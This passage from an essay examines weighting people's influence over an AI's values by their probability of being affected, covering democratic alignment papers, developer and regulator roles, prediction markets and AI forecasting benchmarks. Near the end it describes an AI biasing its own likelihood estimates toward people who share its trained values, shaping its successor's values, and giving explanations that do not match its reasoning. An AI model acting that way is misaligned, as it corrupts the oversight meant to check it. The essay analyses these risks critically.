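Likelihood weights would still vary between people for a system with a narrow purpose, such as one that prioritizes patients in a hospital's emergency department, because most people will never go there. But the hospital might later use the same system to plan operations, or the company that made it might sell it to insurers. Anyone estimating the weights would have to forecast those decisions too.

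Designers could avoid forecasting so far ahead by having the AI recalculate the weights for each decision. The AI would combine preferences that people had already expressed, as the planner did with the neighbours' objections to the dump, weighting them by up-to-date probabilities. Nobody would have to vote each time. This would be more accurate than a single set of weights, but the estimation method would become a permanent part of the AI, and any bias in it would affect every decision.

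There are also far more options, since a value target made up of 20 yes-or-no principles could take more than a million forms. Comparing them in pairs to avoid forecasting the vote would require about 550 billion sets of weights. Voting on each principle separately would work only if its effects didn't depend on the other 19. A rule about respecting users' wishes, for instance, matters much more if no other rule forbids helping users harm someone.

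### Recent work on affected people and AI

Some recent writers want affected people to choose an AI's values. In *Justifications for Democratizing AI Alignment and Their Prospects*, Steingrüber and Kevin Baum (2025) contrast letting moral experts choose with letting the relevant stakeholders choose. Those stakeholders could be everyone affected "directly or indirectly". The case for letting stakeholders choose starts from reasonable disagreement about morality. If nobody can prove that an AI's values are correct, its designers need some other justification for imposing them, and the consent of the people affected might provide it.

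Steingrüber and Baum think the most promising version of this argument is about coercion. An AI assistant that refuses to buy meat doesn't coerce anyone who can easily shop without it or use another assistant, but it may if everyone has to use it. So whether a value target affects people in this sense depends on the product's success, which may depend on the values the company chooses. Forecasting who will be affected would therefore require forecasting the company's market share.

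Democratic procedures also face a "bootstrapping problem", because they have to assume certain values, such as the equality of voters, that some of the people affected might reasonably reject. Likelihood weights would add another such assumption, that a person who is less likely to be affected should have less say. Even if such rules don't have to come from a vote, someone would still have to justify this one.

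Gabriel and Keeling (2025), in *A Matter of Principle*, describe alignment as the fair treatment of people's claims. They think developers should align AI with principles that result from fair processes, so that developers can justify those principles publicly. In their view, telling an AI to follow human intentions, or to be helpful, honest and harmless, gives it too little guidance when several people are involved. Under this approach, any weighting of people's votes would happen in the process that produced the AI's principles, and the AI itself wouldn't calculate anyone's share.

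*The Fair Treatment of Unequal Claims*, a talk that applies John Broome's theory of fairness to AI, comes closest to weighting. It argues that people's claims should count in proportion to their strength, and that algorithms' decisions should include some randomness. But a strong claim isn't the same as a likely effect, as Max's small risk of death on the new road showed. None of this work proposes weighting people by their probability of being affected, and no other work from 2025 or 2026 seems to do so.

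### Developers and public bodies

For now, developers would be the obvious people to make the estimates, because they already write the policies that determine how their systems behave. They also have the best information about what a system can do and where they plan to sell it. *Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026) reports that OpenAI and Anthropic have experimented with democratic deliberation about values, but that neither has fully built the results into its models.

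AI companies also have a conflict of interest. A company that prefers certain values for its AI could overestimate the effect on people who share them, or define "affected" to include paying customers but not people whose jobs disappear. It could even make a biased estimate come true by launching its product first in countries where people like its preferred values, since those people would then be more likely to be affected.

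In *Manipulating Aggregate Societal Values to Bias AI Social Choice Ethics*, Seth Baum describes how someone who wants to control an AI that follows society's values could change who belongs to society, in the extreme case through fertility policy or genocide. This would be easier if AI systems themselves had standing, because a developer could make many copies of them. Likelihood weights would not prevent this, since every copy might be certain to be affected and so get full weight.

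Even a plan meant to treat everyone fairly can give the project's contributors special power. Arbital considers the possibility that most people's idealized wishes would be cruel. As a safeguard, it suggests that the AI first work out the idealized wishes of everyone on Earth. The contributors' own idealized wishes, weighted by how much each person contributed, would then approve or reject the result. While working out people's wishes, the AI would have to ignore any concern they had about this check, because otherwise the check would influence the result it was meant to judge. The contributors could not rewrite the result, which limits the damage they could do. Developers who estimated everyone's weights would have less visible power, because they could change the result without openly rejecting anything.

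A public body would have less to gain from a product's success, and it could be required to explain its decisions. Schuster and Kilov (2025), in *Moral disagreement and the limits of AI value alignment*, argue that people have reason to accept controversial decisions by unelected officials when elected institutions indirectly oversee the officials and the officials can give reasonable justifications, so that people can contest a decision and seek a remedy. Public health officials often meet both conditions. An agency could also meet them if it published its estimates and evidence and gave people a way to appeal.

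A public agency would still have interests of its own. A national agency answers to its own country's voters, but a widely used AI affects people everywhere. The British government's view of who might suffer from Hinkley Point shows how a national body can overlook people abroad. An international agency would have a broader outlook, but governments would compete to control it. Either kind would depend on developers for technical information, so it might repeat their mistakes unless it could inspect and test the systems itself.

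EU law will require some organizations to identify the people an AI is likely to affect. Article 27 of the AI Act applies to public bodies and private providers of public services when they use most kinds of high-risk AI. It also applies to organizations that use AI to assess people's creditworthiness, or to assess risks and set prices for life and health insurance. Before first using such a system, an organization must describe how and how often it will use it, and list the categories of people and groups likely to be affected and the specific risks of harm to them. It must also explain how humans will oversee the system and what it will do if the harm occurs, and notify the national authority that supervises the market. The duty was due to start in August 2026, but amendments that took effect in July 2026 postponed it to 2 December 2027.

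The assessment concerns how one organization uses a system, not which values the developer builds into it. Article 27 sets no minimum probability and doesn't give the listed groups a vote. It also leaves the estimate to the organization that wants to use the AI, though sending the results to an authority provides some check. The lists would be a crude source of likelihood weights, but an agency could use them to decide which groups to study first.

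### Forecasting panels and markets

A panel of independent forecasters, paid for accuracy, could estimate the probabilities. So could traders in a prediction market, where people buy and sell contracts that pay, for example, $1 if an event happens. A price of 30 cents then implies roughly a 30 per cent chance of the event. Both methods reward people for finding evidence that officials have missed.

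But someone who wants more voting weight could buy contracts to raise the estimated risk to people like her. She would lose money if the price was wrong, but she might think the extra votes were worth it, especially if the contracts wouldn't pay out for decades. Market prices also come without reasons, so a person whose vote shrank because the price fell would have no reasoning to dispute. A panel could at least publish its reasoning.

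Panels and markets also share the problem that forecasts can be checked only for the option that is chosen. Suppose officials must choose between value targets X and Y and will choose the one less likely to harm a certain group. A forecaster thinks the chance of harm is 50 per cent under X and 90 per cent under Y. Her penalty is her squared error on the option that officials choose. If she is honest, they choose X and her expected penalty is 0.25. If she says that X has a 95 per cent chance of harm, they choose Y and her expected penalty is 0.09. Because nobody tests her false claim about X, she does better by steering officials towards the worse target, whose effects are easier to predict.

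Yiling Chen and colleagues, in *Decision Markets with Good Incentives* (2011), found that officials can make honesty strictly better than lying in every case only if they give each option some chance of being chosen, including those that the forecasts count against. They can then divide the forecaster's penalty by the probability of the choice they made. If Y has a 1 per cent chance of being chosen, her penalty for an error about Y is 100 times as large, which exactly offsets its being 100 times less likely to count. Her expected penalty is then the sum of her expected errors on both options, whichever one officials favour. In the example, that sum is 0.25 + 0.09 = 0.34 if she is honest and 0.54 if she lies about X.

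A town could use this method to choose between two bus routes, since an occasional bad route does little harm. The method is far harder to accept for an AI's values, because officials would have to be willing to install a target they believed was dangerous, perhaps permanently, to keep the forecasters honest. They could make the chance of installing it tiny, but at one in a million the penalty would be a million times as large, and no forecaster could pay it. If officials did draw the dangerous target, they would be strongly tempted to ignore the draw, and forecasters who expected this would again have no reason to be honest about that target.

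A note added to the Arbital page in 2023 gives a related warning, which Yudkowsky credits to Thomas Cederborg. It concerns a bargaining model in which each person starts with an equal chance of becoming dictator. If 1 per cent of people would create a hell that was 100 times as bad as everyone else's heaven was good, the average result would be slightly worse than nothing (0.99 × 1 − 0.01 × 100 = −0.01). The hostile minority could then demand almost anything in return for doing no harm. A lottery was the safest way to make likelihood weights self-consistent, but it carries the same danger when the winner would control a very powerful AI.

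Small trials would be a safer source of evidence. Developers could randomly assign different targets to hospitals or cities and pay forecasters for accurately predicting each result. But the stakes are highest when the whole world depends on one system, and a trial in ten cities can't show what would happen then.

### The AI itself

An AI could make billions of individual estimates, which no panel could do. Its general forecasting skill is easy to test on current events. In ForecastBench, the Forecasting Research Institute asks people and AI models for the probabilities of events that haven't happened yet, so no model can have seen the answers. The questions come from forecasting platforms and from regularly updated data such as economic statistics. Scores are squared errors adjusted for difficulty, so lower is better. Someone who always answered 50 per cent would score 0.25.

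In results the institute published in October 2025, superforecasters (people with an exceptional forecasting record) scored 0.081, and the best model, GPT-4.5, scored 0.101. The institute projected from its trend line that AI would catch up around November 2026, with a plausible range from December 2025 to January 2028. Professional forecasters also beat the best AI systems in a tournament that the forecasting platform Metaculus held in spring 2025. Models have improved a great deal since then, so these results don't show the limit of what AI can do.

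Even a model that beat every superforecaster might be poor at setting likelihood weights. The questions on these benchmarks are precisely worded, and the scored ones have answers that come soon enough to check. "Will this value target affect Kenyan farmers over the next 50 years?" has neither feature. People would first have to agree on what counts as an effect and on what would have happened under another target.

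Squared error also barely reflects mistakes in small probabilities. Suppose a group's true risk is one in a million and a model estimates it at one in a thousand. The mistake adds about 0.000001 to the model's expected score, too little to notice on any leaderboard, but it makes the group's voting weight a thousand times too large. In the asteroid example, it would have turned 8,000 votes into 8 million. Other scoring rules penalize such errors more, but testing one-in-a-million forecasts would still take millions of cases.

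The AI's conflict of interest is unusual because it would be forecasting the effects of its own future behaviour. It could make its estimates accurate by acting to fulfil them. If its training had given it a preference for certain values, it could also give more weight to people who shared them, and those people would then help choose its successor's values. This might happen without any intention to deceive, since a model trained mostly on text from rich countries may have more information about how a decision would affect people there.

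Yudkowsky's proposal relies on an AI to model everyone's wishes, so he had to consider how far people should trust it. His general rule is to trust nothing until you see that it works better than you do. When people's wishes are too hard to predict, he wants a young AI to stop and call a programmer instead of guessing. He also considers appointing a "Last Judge", who would look at the predicted outcome and answer only yes or no. According to Arbital, someone who sees the outcome may catch a disastrous error, but may also be tempted to reject a good outcome out of prejudice, as ancient Greeks might have rejected a future without glorious deaths in battle.

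A yes-or-no check on the whole outcome wouldn't help someone who thought her own weight was wrong. She would need to know what evidence the AI had used, which people it had compared her with, and how different choices would change her weight. An AI can produce a fluent explanation that doesn't match how it reached its estimate, so she would also need someone who could rerun the calculation with different assumptions. For a narrow system such as the hospital's, a public agency could do that, and could compare the estimates with the patients who actually arrived.
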